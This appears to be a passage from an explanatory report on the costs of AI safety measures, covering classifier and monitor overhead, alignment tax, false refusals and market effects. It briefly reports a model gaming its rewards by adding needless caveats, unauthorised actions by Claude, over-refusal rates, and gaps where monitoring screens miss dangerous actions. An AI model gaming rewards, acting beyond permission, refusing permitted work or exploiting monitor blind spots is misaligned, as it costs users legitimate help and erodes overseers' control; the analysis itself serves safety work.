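As long as the overhead stays at 6 percent, the company's useful computing power stays a constant 23 days behind where it would otherwise be. If the company doubled the share of its work that it monitors from 30 to 60 percent, the delay would grow by another 22 days.

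A given overhead is equivalent to a shorter delay when computing power grows faster. A 6 percent overhead is equivalent to a 15-day delay if computing power grows fourfold a year, and a 31-day delay if it doubles.

Capability delay differs from these days of growth because it also depends on progress in algorithms and on whether the chips come from customers or from research. For example, if a company spends half its computing power on research and the whole 6 percent loss comes from that half, research would have 12 percent less computing power.

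### How Anthropic's filters became cheaper

Anthropic's figures are the best public evidence on how far engineering can reduce a safeguard's overhead, because they cover several versions of the same safeguard. The safeguard is a set of classifiers, models that sort text into permitted and prohibited. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues costed a version with one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers, and found that it added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference. An earlier prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same type of model they guarded. The researchers cut the cost by building them from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku version was cheaper than all three alternatives they tested, which used Sonnet with written instructions as the filter instead of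 a specially trained classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. Its table sets the computing power used by an implementation of the two-classifier design at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | Starting point |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | A larger model now reads the answers |
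| Cheap classifier first, expensive one second | 27.8 | Only about 10 percent of traffic reaches the expensive classifier, and the software is more efficient |
| Probe first, expensive classifier second | 3.5 | The first stage is almost free, and only about 5.5 percent of traffic goes further |

The first change made the system use more computing power, which Anthropic accepted because a classifier makes better judgements when it sees a request and its answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports "a 50% increase in compute", which refers to the filter's own computing power. If the earlier filter added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model, the new one would add about 36 percent. Reading the 50 percent as a share of the model's computing power would wrongly give 74 percent.

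The two-stage design then produced most of the reduction in compute. Its first classifier uses about a third as much compute as its second. If running the second on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the first on all traffic and the second on 10% of it takes 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. Most of that goes to the first classifier because it has to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the second classifier from a newer model and improved the software around it, and these changes alone cut compute use to a third.

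Replacing the first classifier with a probe cut the system's computation from 0.43 to 0.055 on the same scale, or to about an eighth. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it doesn't need to process the text separately. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

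*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of candidates. In Anthropic's case, the system that used the least compute of the four also had the lowest rate of serious failures in testing, so the reduction in compute did not come from weaker protection.

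Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1 percent if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. The earlier figure of 23.7 percent was for a Sonnet model. Opus models cost more to run, so part of the fall could come from dividing by a larger number. The same filter would add about 3 percent to the cost of a model that costs a third as much to run. The fall from 100 to 3.5 in the table is better evidence of progress because it compares the filters themselves.

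If a developer uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, as in Gan's reference path, a 23.7 percent overhead on that part equals about 40 days of growth in computing power at 2.5-fold a year. A 1 percent overhead equals less than two days. An estimate of a safeguard's overhead can be badly outdated within a year, and a developer that quotes the figure for a first version may be overstating the overhead of later ones.

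OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 1 percent cover different tasks. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few prohibited subjects in conversations. OpenAI's investigators have to work out whether an AI agent did something unauthorised during a long task, which takes far more reading.

### Reserving expensive checks for risky actions

A developer can limit the computing power a safety check uses by applying it to only some actions. If a check takes 100 times as much computing power as the action it examines, checking every action would raise total computing use about a hundredfold, while checking one action in a thousand would raise it by 10 percent. The objection that competition makes expensive safety checks unaffordable usually assumes that the developer has to apply them to everything.

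At that price, a developer could have several models examine an action independently, or use a slower model that it has tested much more thoroughly. This might be worthwhile for a change to a company's main database, but it would not be for a change to a test copy on someone's laptop.

The weakness of this selective approach is that someone has to identify the risky actions first. As *Exstill* points out, the strong classifier in a two-stage system checks only the traffic that the low-compute screen flags. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, 100 of which are dangerous. If the screen flags 1 percent of all actions, including 90 of the dangerous ones, even a perfect second check will miss the other 10.

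A more sensitive screen uses more computing power because it flags more actions for a second check. Suppose the second check takes ten times as much computing power as the action, and flagging 1 percent of actions catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. The overhead is then 10 percent. If the developer has to flag 5 percent to catch 99, the overhead rises to 50 percent, so catching the additional nine takes four times as much computing power as catching the first 90. The low figure of one action in a thousand is therefore realistic only where risky actions are easy to recognise.

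Developers can make suspicious actions easier to recognise by limiting what most AI agents can do, just as companies let only a few employees make payments from the main bank account. If only a few agents can reach a model's weights or change the monitoring software, the developer can check those agents closely without guessing which of a million actions is suspicious. Restricting access takes engineering work and slows down anyone who has to request it. It also doesn't catch harm that builds up through many ordinary steps. To find that, a monitor has to read whole sequences of activity, as the later stages of OpenAI's monitoring do, and this takes more computing power than judging one action at a time.

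### What idle chips cost

When a developer pauses a training run, the chips continue to lose value. If a chip costs $35,000 and the company writes it off over four years, it loses about $24 in value a day, or $1 an hour. Pausing a run on 10,000 such chips would cost about $240,000 a day, or $3.4 million over two weeks. The networking equipment and the building would add to this. Switching the chips off would save about $2 a day per chip in electricity, assuming each draws one kilowatt at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

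The real loss is the work the chips would have done. The write-off is a low estimate of that loss, since a company buys a chip only if it expects the chip to earn more than it costs. But the write-off applies to a chip that sits idle, and a paused run rarely idles all its chips, because other work continues, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

If 8,000 of the 10,000 chips move to other work that is half as valuable, the loss is equivalent to 6,000 idle chips, or $2.0 million over the two weeks. If the other work is just as valuable as the paused run, only the 2,000 idle chips count, and the loss is about $0.7 million. Multiplying the size of the paused run by the length of the pause therefore gives the most the pause could have cost at a given price per chip.

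Discarding finished work is different, because the chip time has already been used and can't be reassigned. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to game its rewards, for example by adding too many caveats to score well on honesty, so the company went back to a version that hadn't learned this. For a hypothetical run on 10,000 chips, three days would cost $720,000 at the write-off rate, plus electricity. Some of this is an ordinary product cost, since customers don't want needless caveats either.

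### Staff moved to safety work

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

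Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported the reassignment together with the pauses that followed the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's own account shows that the reassignment began months earlier, so it shouldn't be counted as part of the response to those incidents.

If the 150 engineers were away for three months and each costs the company an assumed $500,000 a year, their time was worth about $19 million. The company's real loss was the features they would have built. If those would have earned $20 million a month and all arrived three months late, the loss would be $60 million. Not all of that would be a cost of AI safety, because any company with valuable secrets and paying customers needs security and reliable software. Anthropic gave no number for the researchers, whose time may have been more expensive because few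 people can do their usual work.

Staff time can also limit how fast a safety measure works. By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated tools were finding faults in its RL environments, the tasks and scoring rules used in training, faster than people could judge them. The company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Extra chips would have done little to shorten this pause. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs.

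OpenAI's monitoring also needs people on call. The 20 percent overhead doesn't include their time or the cost of interrupting a run. When a serious alert arrives, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If there are 20 alerts a day and each occupies three people for half an hour, that takes 30 working hours a day, or about four full-time staff, and more to cover nights and weekends. If an alert stops a run on 10,000 chips, each hour of the pause costs another $10,000 at the write-off rate.

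Staff time can save computing power. Twenty-nine Anthropic employees signed the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. If each spent three months on the work, at the same assumed salary cost, their time cost about $3.6 million. For every $100 million a year that a company spends on inference, a fall in overhead from 23.7 to 1 percent saves almost $23 million a year. Outside testers cost less than staff. Sharma and colleagues paid them $95,000 in total for an estimated 4,720 hours of trying to break the prototype, or about $20 an hour. The rate was low because most of the money was reserved for testers who at least partly succeeded.

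### Pledged and delivered compute

Developers sometimes promise a share of their computing power to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to "superalignment", meaning research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, over the next four years. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent monitoring overhead of 2026, which is the extra compute used to run a safeguard.

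Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Soon afterwards, Fortune magazine reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent.

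The pledge could mean a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, or a fifth of one year's output from those chips spread over four years, which would be a quarter as much computing power.

The pledge also covered a fixed stock of chips, while the company's total computing power was growing. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 8 percent of it after one year and about 3 percent after two. Over the full four years, the pledge would amount to about 2 percent of the company's computing power on the more generous reading and about 0.5 percent on the less generous one. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while using a small and shrinking share of its computing power for this research.

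The delivered share is the chip-hours that safety researchers actually used in a given period, divided by all the chip-hours the company used in that period. Deciding which work counts as safety research is harder. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer that counts all such training as safety research could meet a 20 percent pledge by doing only what it had already planned.

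## How much performance does the measure take away?

A safety measure can also make a model worse at ordinary work. Researchers usually report this loss as a benchmark delta, the difference in test score between a model with the measure and the same model without it:

benchmark delta = score with the measure − score without it

If a model answers 80 percent of a test correctly before some safety training and 78 percent afterwards, the delta is −2 points.

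The two models should be identical except for the safety measure. They need the same starting point and the same amount of other training, and testers should give both the same questions, instructions, tools and time to reason. If the model with the safety measure also has a shorter time limit, the difference in performance includes the effect of that limit.

Researchers measure performance loss against different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model, so the loss it reports includes the effect of every later training stage. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares a reasoning model just before and just after its safety training, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the safety measure.

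Developers rarely publish a version of their model without safety training, so outsiders have to build a substitute. *Who Pays More for Safety?* does this for four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, altering each model's weights to remove a single internal pattern that is active when the model refuses a request. The altered models answer requests they used to refuse, but safety training's other effects remain. The method can therefore measure how much performance is lost to refusals, but it could miss a loss of skill in mathematics, for example.

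### InstructGPT

OpenAI measured an alignment tax when it used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people. It then had people rank the model's own answers and used reinforcement learning to reward the kind they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common sense test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation.

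OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original pretraining, so that the model still trained on predicting ordinary text while it learned to give preferred answers. Scores improved on all the affected tests. HellaSwag rose above GPT-3's level, but translation, DROP and a later version of SQuAD remained below it. People liked the answers about as much as before. OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this made the preferred behaviour noticeably weaker and never fully restored DROP and SQuAD.

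Most of the original loss therefore came from the training recipe, and an estimate based on the first attempt would have overstated it. The tests also covered only a small part of what customers did. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. On the kinds of prompts customers submitted, people preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time.

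### Safety training for reasoning models

Performance losses were much larger when researchers added safety training to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained each copy on one of two sets of 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal follows each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long, varied reasoning.

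They then tested the models on mathematics and science, and asked each of them 1,000 harmful questions.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its performance by 31 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. SafeChain lowered performance by 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

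These losses came from a short, separate round of safety training, and a careful developer would probably lose less. The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and included nothing to preserve reasoning. Huang and colleagues had simplified DeepSeek's process for the experiment. DeepSeek itself trained its R1 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the final stage, an approach similar to OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT.

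The results for two other models suggest that the same gain in safety doesn't always come with the same loss of ability. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, a difficult science test, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing. LIMO32B lost 8 points on the same test, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

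A change in benchmark score is hard to judge without knowing how much safety improved. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Filtering the training data seems to reduce general ability much less. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which amounted to 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version added a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed.

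Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice to reach that total, so a shorter training run could not explain a lower score. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in common sense, reading or general knowledge across 53 subjects other than biology. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material.

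The filtering itself used less than 1 percent of the computing power for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour.

This is a strong experimental design because the models with and without the measure went through the same training from the beginning. But they were weak models by 2025 standards, and tests of common sense can't show whether a filtered model would be worse at medical research. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) covers subjects closer to the filtered one. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents slightly reduced ability in biology, which was close to the filtered subject, and had no effect on more distant subjects. Within the filtered subject, the model answered health questions correctly up to 20 times less often. The filter was meant to have this effect,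 but a doctor or a patient would still count it as a loss.

### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from the amount of training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human judgements of which answers are more helpful. Training on all the data lowered its average on five general tests from 76.9 to 71.5. Training on a random part of the data lowered it only to 74.8 and still produced 84 percent of the gain in alignment. Programming was an exception, with a larger drop on the smaller dataset.

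The choice of tests can change whether a model's average score rises or falls after safety training, because a gain on a test close to the training's aim can hide losses on others. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) applies a safety training method called ABS-Align to four models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters and gives each model five tests. All four models improved by 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other four tests, 10 of the 16 scores fell, 5 rose and 1 stayed the same. Gemma-2-2B's average rose by 0.7 points across all five tests but fell by 1.4 points when TruthfulQA was left out.

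The performance loss also depends on how a developer adds the measure. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding synthetic examples about AI behaviour to the pretraining data had only a marginal effect on general ability. For reasoning models, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off. But Huang and colleagues found a far greater loss of ability with the shorter examples, so length alone can't explain the loss.

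The performance loss from a safety measure can shrink or grow with model size. Askell and colleagues found that a safety prompt hurt small models at programming and slightly helped the largest. Data filtering becomes more effective as models grow, so larger models lose more performance in the filtered subject. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, so their exact results are a poor guide to how much performance a frontier developer would lose.

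### False refusals

A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. Most benchmarks miss this loss of performance because few of their questions resemble dangerous requests. For example, a safeguard can leave a model's mathematics score unchanged but block so many legitimate questions about viruses that the model is useless to a virologist.

The basic measure is simple:

false refusal rate = legitimate requests blocked ÷ all legitimate requests

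It is hard to decide which requests are legitimate, so developers often report how many requests a safeguard blocks in total, which is easier to count. The computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons fell sharply, and the classifiers also came to block very few requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent for theirs.

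The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are much broader. When they trigger, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The figure includes requests that the safeguards were right to block, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false refusal. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.25 percent chance of triggering the safeguards, they would trigger at least once in about 5 percent of sessions with 20 requests.

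Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It accepted more false refusals to shorten the launch delay, so an estimate that counted only the delay would leave out those extra refusals.

Outside testers encountered the safeguards more often. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 sent about 8 percent of its tasks to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. It published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

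The choice between the two scores can matter more than the model's actual loss of ability. Suppose Fable 5 would score 80 percent on a test without safeguards, Opus 4.8 would score 70 percent, and the safeguards affect 8 percent of the questions, which are no harder than the rest. If Opus 4.8 answers the affected questions, the score is 79.2 percent, which is the right figure for a customer who can use those answers. Counting refusals as failures gives 73.6 percent, the right figure for a customer who can't.

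Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, so it is almost ideal for comparison. Anthropic could run both on the same legitimate tasks and attribute nearly all of the difference in performance to those safeguards. Outsiders could not run this test because Mythos 5 was not publicly available.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how much false refusals depend on the subject. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on general policy, wellbeing and bias. On coding tasks related to hacking, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Fable 5.1 had fewer false refusals than Fable 5 at launch, though Anthropic said its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. A low average understates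 the effect on a security researcher whose work falls in the subject where most false refusals occur.

### Converting a score into compute

A 2-point loss can be trivial or very hard to make up, depending on the test. Converting losses into extra inference compute makes them easier to compare. Suppose the original model scores 80 percent when it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question. The safer model scores 78 percent with the same number of tokens and reaches 80 percent with 13,000. If each token takes the same compute, the performance tax is a 30 percent increase in inference compute.

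The method doesn't work if the safer model can't reach the original score with any amount of compute. It also doesn't work for false refusals, because more inference compute doesn't make a refusal more useful.

How much a tax matters also depends on how much work it applies to. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines AI doing safety research that would take 1 percent of the cost of developing a new model. A tax of 1,000 percent would be ruinous for a product sold to customers, but it would raise the cost of that research to only 11 percent of the model's development cost.

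The conversion also works for training compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare data filtering with selective gradient masking. In selective gradient masking, text labelled as dangerous can change only a small, reserved set of the model's parameters during training. The developer then sets those parameters to zero to delete the dangerous knowledge stored there.

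They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. To convert the losses into compute, they also trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve:

prediction error = α × C^(−β)

Here *C* is the training compute, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results. The curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same error as the altered one. The compute penalty is the share of the altered model's training compute that the ordinary model would not have needed.

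| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Also filter out related subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The high penalties for biology are intended. The other two columns show side effects. The penalty from masking was only 5 percent on general knowledge (6 percent elsewhere in the paper) but 38 percent on subjects close to biology.

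A 5 percent penalty means that an ordinary model could have reached the same result with 95 percent of the compute. If extra training helps both models at the same rate, the developer can calculate what it needs to catch up:

extra compute = 1 ÷ (1 − penalty) − 1

This gives an increase in compute of about 5 percent for general knowledge and 61 percent for the related subjects. Available compute grows 2.5-fold a year, so it takes about 20 days to grow by the first amount and 190 days to grow by the second.

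The negative penalties for filtering are gains in performance. The filtered models were trained with the same total compute, so more of it went to general subjects. *Deep Ignorance* replaced the removed text in a similar way, which may also have helped its filtered models. A developer that has run out of good replacement text might not see the same benefit.

Shilov and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept. The model was tiny, and prediction error on Wikipedia may not reflect performance on real tasks. Their method can produce a full model for vetted researchers and a restricted one for everyone else from one training run, which could reduce the loss to legitimate users. But the version with the strongest removal was poor at biology even before the deletion. A milder version had a biology penalty of 30 percent before the deletion and 88 percent after.

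### The price of readable reasoning

A developer may also give up performance to keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task, from its written reasoning. OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, had each model reason for different lengths of time, and compared them at equal ability in mathematics, science and programming.

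A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more inference compute, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI also uses the term for the small amount of ability a developer gives up by choosing the smaller model instead of using the same extra compute to let the larger one reason for longer.

The compute for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's parameters times the tokens it writes. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2,000 tokens for a task, and one with 25 billion needs 12,000. The smaller model uses 50 percent more compute. It may also take longer to answer, a delay that OpenAI did not include.

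OpenAI gives no general percentage for this tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Asking a model follow-up questions about a suspicious answer is cheaper, because the developer pays for the extra reasoning only when needed.

The tax may grow if the strongest models become able to solve hard problems without writing out their steps, because a developer that insists on readable steps would then give up more speed and compute. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers saw signs that OpenAI's Astra relies less on written reasoning.

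### How small a loss can a test detect?

Many published deltas are smaller than the random error of the test. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of that random error, is:

standard error of one score = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 80 percent accuracy on 500 questions, this is about 1.8 points. The difference between two independent runs has a larger error, because both scores vary:

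√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, so this test can reliably detect only losses of 5 points or more. A one-point loss on this test is five questions. The testers would need 12,800 questions for a one-point loss to equal two standard errors.

A paired comparison is much more precise. It gives both models the same questions and looks only at those where the results differ. Suppose the original model gets 400 of 500 questions right and the safer one gets 395. The safer model fails 15 questions that the original solved and solves 10 that the original failed. The standard error of the difference is then about 1 point (√25 ÷ 500), instead of 2.5 points without pairing. A 1-point drop is still too small to distinguish from noise, but about 2,000 questions would be enough if the models disagreed at the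 same rate.

Pairing removes the error from one model getting easier questions. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and testers can reduce the resulting error by averaging several attempts at each question. Neither method shows whether the same safety training would have the same effect on another copy of the model. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training, as Shilov and colleagues did three times.

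*Safety Tax* reports a one-point loss for the DeepSeek model. The published percentages fit a test of 198 questions, so the model got two fewer right. A difference that small is no evidence of a real loss, though it doesn't rule out one of several points. The 31-point fall with DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance.

Random error can also make a safety tax appear where none exists. *SAVeR²* defines the tax as the drop in score, or zero if the score stays the same or rises. If a measure has no effect and the standard error is 2.5 points, researchers who average this tax over many experiments will find a loss of about 1 point, because the definition counts chance gains as zero. They can avoid this bias by including the gains in the average.

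More questions don't help much if they are too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and both models solve the 480 easy ones. Of the 20 hard ones, the original model solves 10 and the safer model solves 5. The safer model solves half as many hard questions, but its score is only one point lower, at 97 percent instead of 98.

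A customer could notice a one-point drop in accuracy on a long task. If a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of such jobs. At 97 percent, it finishes 22 percent.

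## How much revenue and market share does the measure cost?

When a safety measure weakens a model, delays its release or makes it more likely to refuse requests, some customers spend less on the model. The developer's loss depends on what those customers do instead.

In an invented example, a company releases a model 30 days late and earns $100 million less that month than it would have. Of this, $20 million would have come from customers who have a fixed job to do, such as translating an archive, and who wait for the new model. The company gets their money a month later, which at an interest rate of 10 percent a year costs it only about $160,000.

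Customers who account for another $50 million go to a rival. If they return after a month, the company loses $50 million. If they stay away for a year and would have kept spending at the same rate, it loses $600 million. Nobody earns the remaining $30 million, because no other model can do the work or customers decide it isn't worth doing.

Most AI revenue is hard to recover after a delay because customers pay for continuous use. A programmer who subscribes a month late pays for one fewer month, unless they also cancel a month later than they would have.

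Lost revenue also differs from lost profit, because a company saves some expenses when it sells less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent, or an operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Suppose the company had lost $1 billion of that revenue and saved $400 million in computing costs. Its profit would have fallen by $600 million, or about a third. Multiplying the lost revenue by the 11 percent margin would greatly understate the loss, at $110 million, because salaries and research costs don't fall when sales do. If Anthropic had already paid for the chips and had no other use for them, its profit would have fallen by the full $1 billion.

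### A model of market share

Economists often use the logit model to predict how buyers divide among competing products. Each buyer's valuation of a product has two parts: a value *v* that is the same for all buyers and reflects quality, price and convenience, and a random part that reflects the buyer's own needs and tastes. Everyone buys the product with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow a certain bell-shaped curve (the Gumbel distribution), a product's market share is:

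share = exp(v) ÷ sum of exp(v) over all products

Here exp(v) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *v*.

Suppose four equal rivals each have a *v* of 0. Since exp(0) is 1, each has a share of 1 ÷ 4, or 25 percent. One of them then adopts a safety measure that lowers its *v* by 0.1, and the others do not. Its exp(v) falls to 0.905, so its new share is:

0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 23.2 percent

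The company loses 1.8 percentage points of the market, which is about 7 percent of its sales. In a market worth $200 billion a year, that is about $3.7 billion.

| Drop in *v* | Share of the company with the measure | Share of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 25.6% |
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 29.7% |

For a small drop *d*, a company loses a share of its own sales roughly equal to *d* × (1 − its market share). A company with 5 percent of the market loses a larger share of its sales than one with 25 percent, because more of its customers' alternatives belong to rivals.

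In this version of the model, every customer buys from one of the four companies. Economists can add buying nothing as a fifth option. If that option also has a *v* of 0, each company starts with 20 percent, and the company with the measure falls to 18.4 percent. Three quarters of its loss goes to rivals, and the other quarter is revenue that no company receives.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that customers who leave divide among the rivals in proportion to the rivals' shares. In reality, a company that loses customers who are programmers will lose most of them to whichever rival is best at programming. A measure that affects one group of customers can therefore cost more than the formula predicts if that group has a close substitute, and less if it doesn't.

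### How readily do customers switch?

Nobody can observe *v* directly, but customers' reactions to prices give some idea of its scale. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and co-authors, 2025) estimated that a 1 percent rise in a model's price reduces its use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. On that estimate, a price rise of a little under 7 percent would cause the 7 percent loss of sales in the example. A developer could therefore ask whether its customers would mind the measure more than paying about 7 percent extra.

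Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. New models gained most of their users within weeks. Some drew users mainly from existing models, while others mostly added new use. Many applications used several models at once, so a customer could shift spending from one company to another without cancelling anything. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch easily, and a bank that has an annual contract and has spent months on its own testing will probably move more slowly.

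PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, reported that business customers provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in June and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year. Mowshowitz describes the following quarter as a weak period for the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', yet revenue grew by 45 percent in three months. Customers may have been slow to leave, or the market may have grown so fast that Anthropic's sales rose even as it lost share. Total revenue doesn't show which explanation is right.

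A temporary measure loses a company less market share if customers are slow to switch. Suppose a fifth of customers reconsider their choice of model each quarter. In the four-company example, the share of the company with the measure would fall from 25 to 24.6 percent after one quarter and to 23.9 percent after a year. If the company removed the nuisance after three months, it would have lost 0.4 points instead of the 1.8 it would eventually lose if the nuisance stayed. But the customers who left would also be slow to return.

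### When chips are scarce

A company that can't serve all its customers loses less revenue from a delay than one that can. Suppose customers want enough AI use to occupy 120,000 chips, and the company has 100,000. If a safety measure reduces demand to 110,000 chips, the company still sells everything it can produce and loses no revenue. If the measure reduces demand to 90,000, the company loses the revenue from 10,000 chips, although demand has fallen by 30,000.

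A late launch can still reduce revenue during a chip shortage if customers would pay more for the new model. Suppose 50,000 chips are busy serving an old model that earns $6 per chip-hour, and the new one would earn $7. A 30-day delay loses $1 on each of 36 million chip-hours, or $36 million in total. An analyst who counted all the new model's revenue as lost would get $252 million.

This probably applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered in April 2026 only to a limited group doing defensive security work. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, said that Anthropic probably didn't have enough chips to serve the model widely. He was an outsider inferring this from the model's apparent size. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics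 Of Enterprise AI* mentions new usage limits that frustrated many Anthropic customers, which is consistent with a chip shortage. But a company may also limit use because it sells some subscriptions below cost.

A chip shortage can make a launch delay cheap but a monitoring system expensive, because monitoring uses chips and the shortage raises their opportunity cost.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

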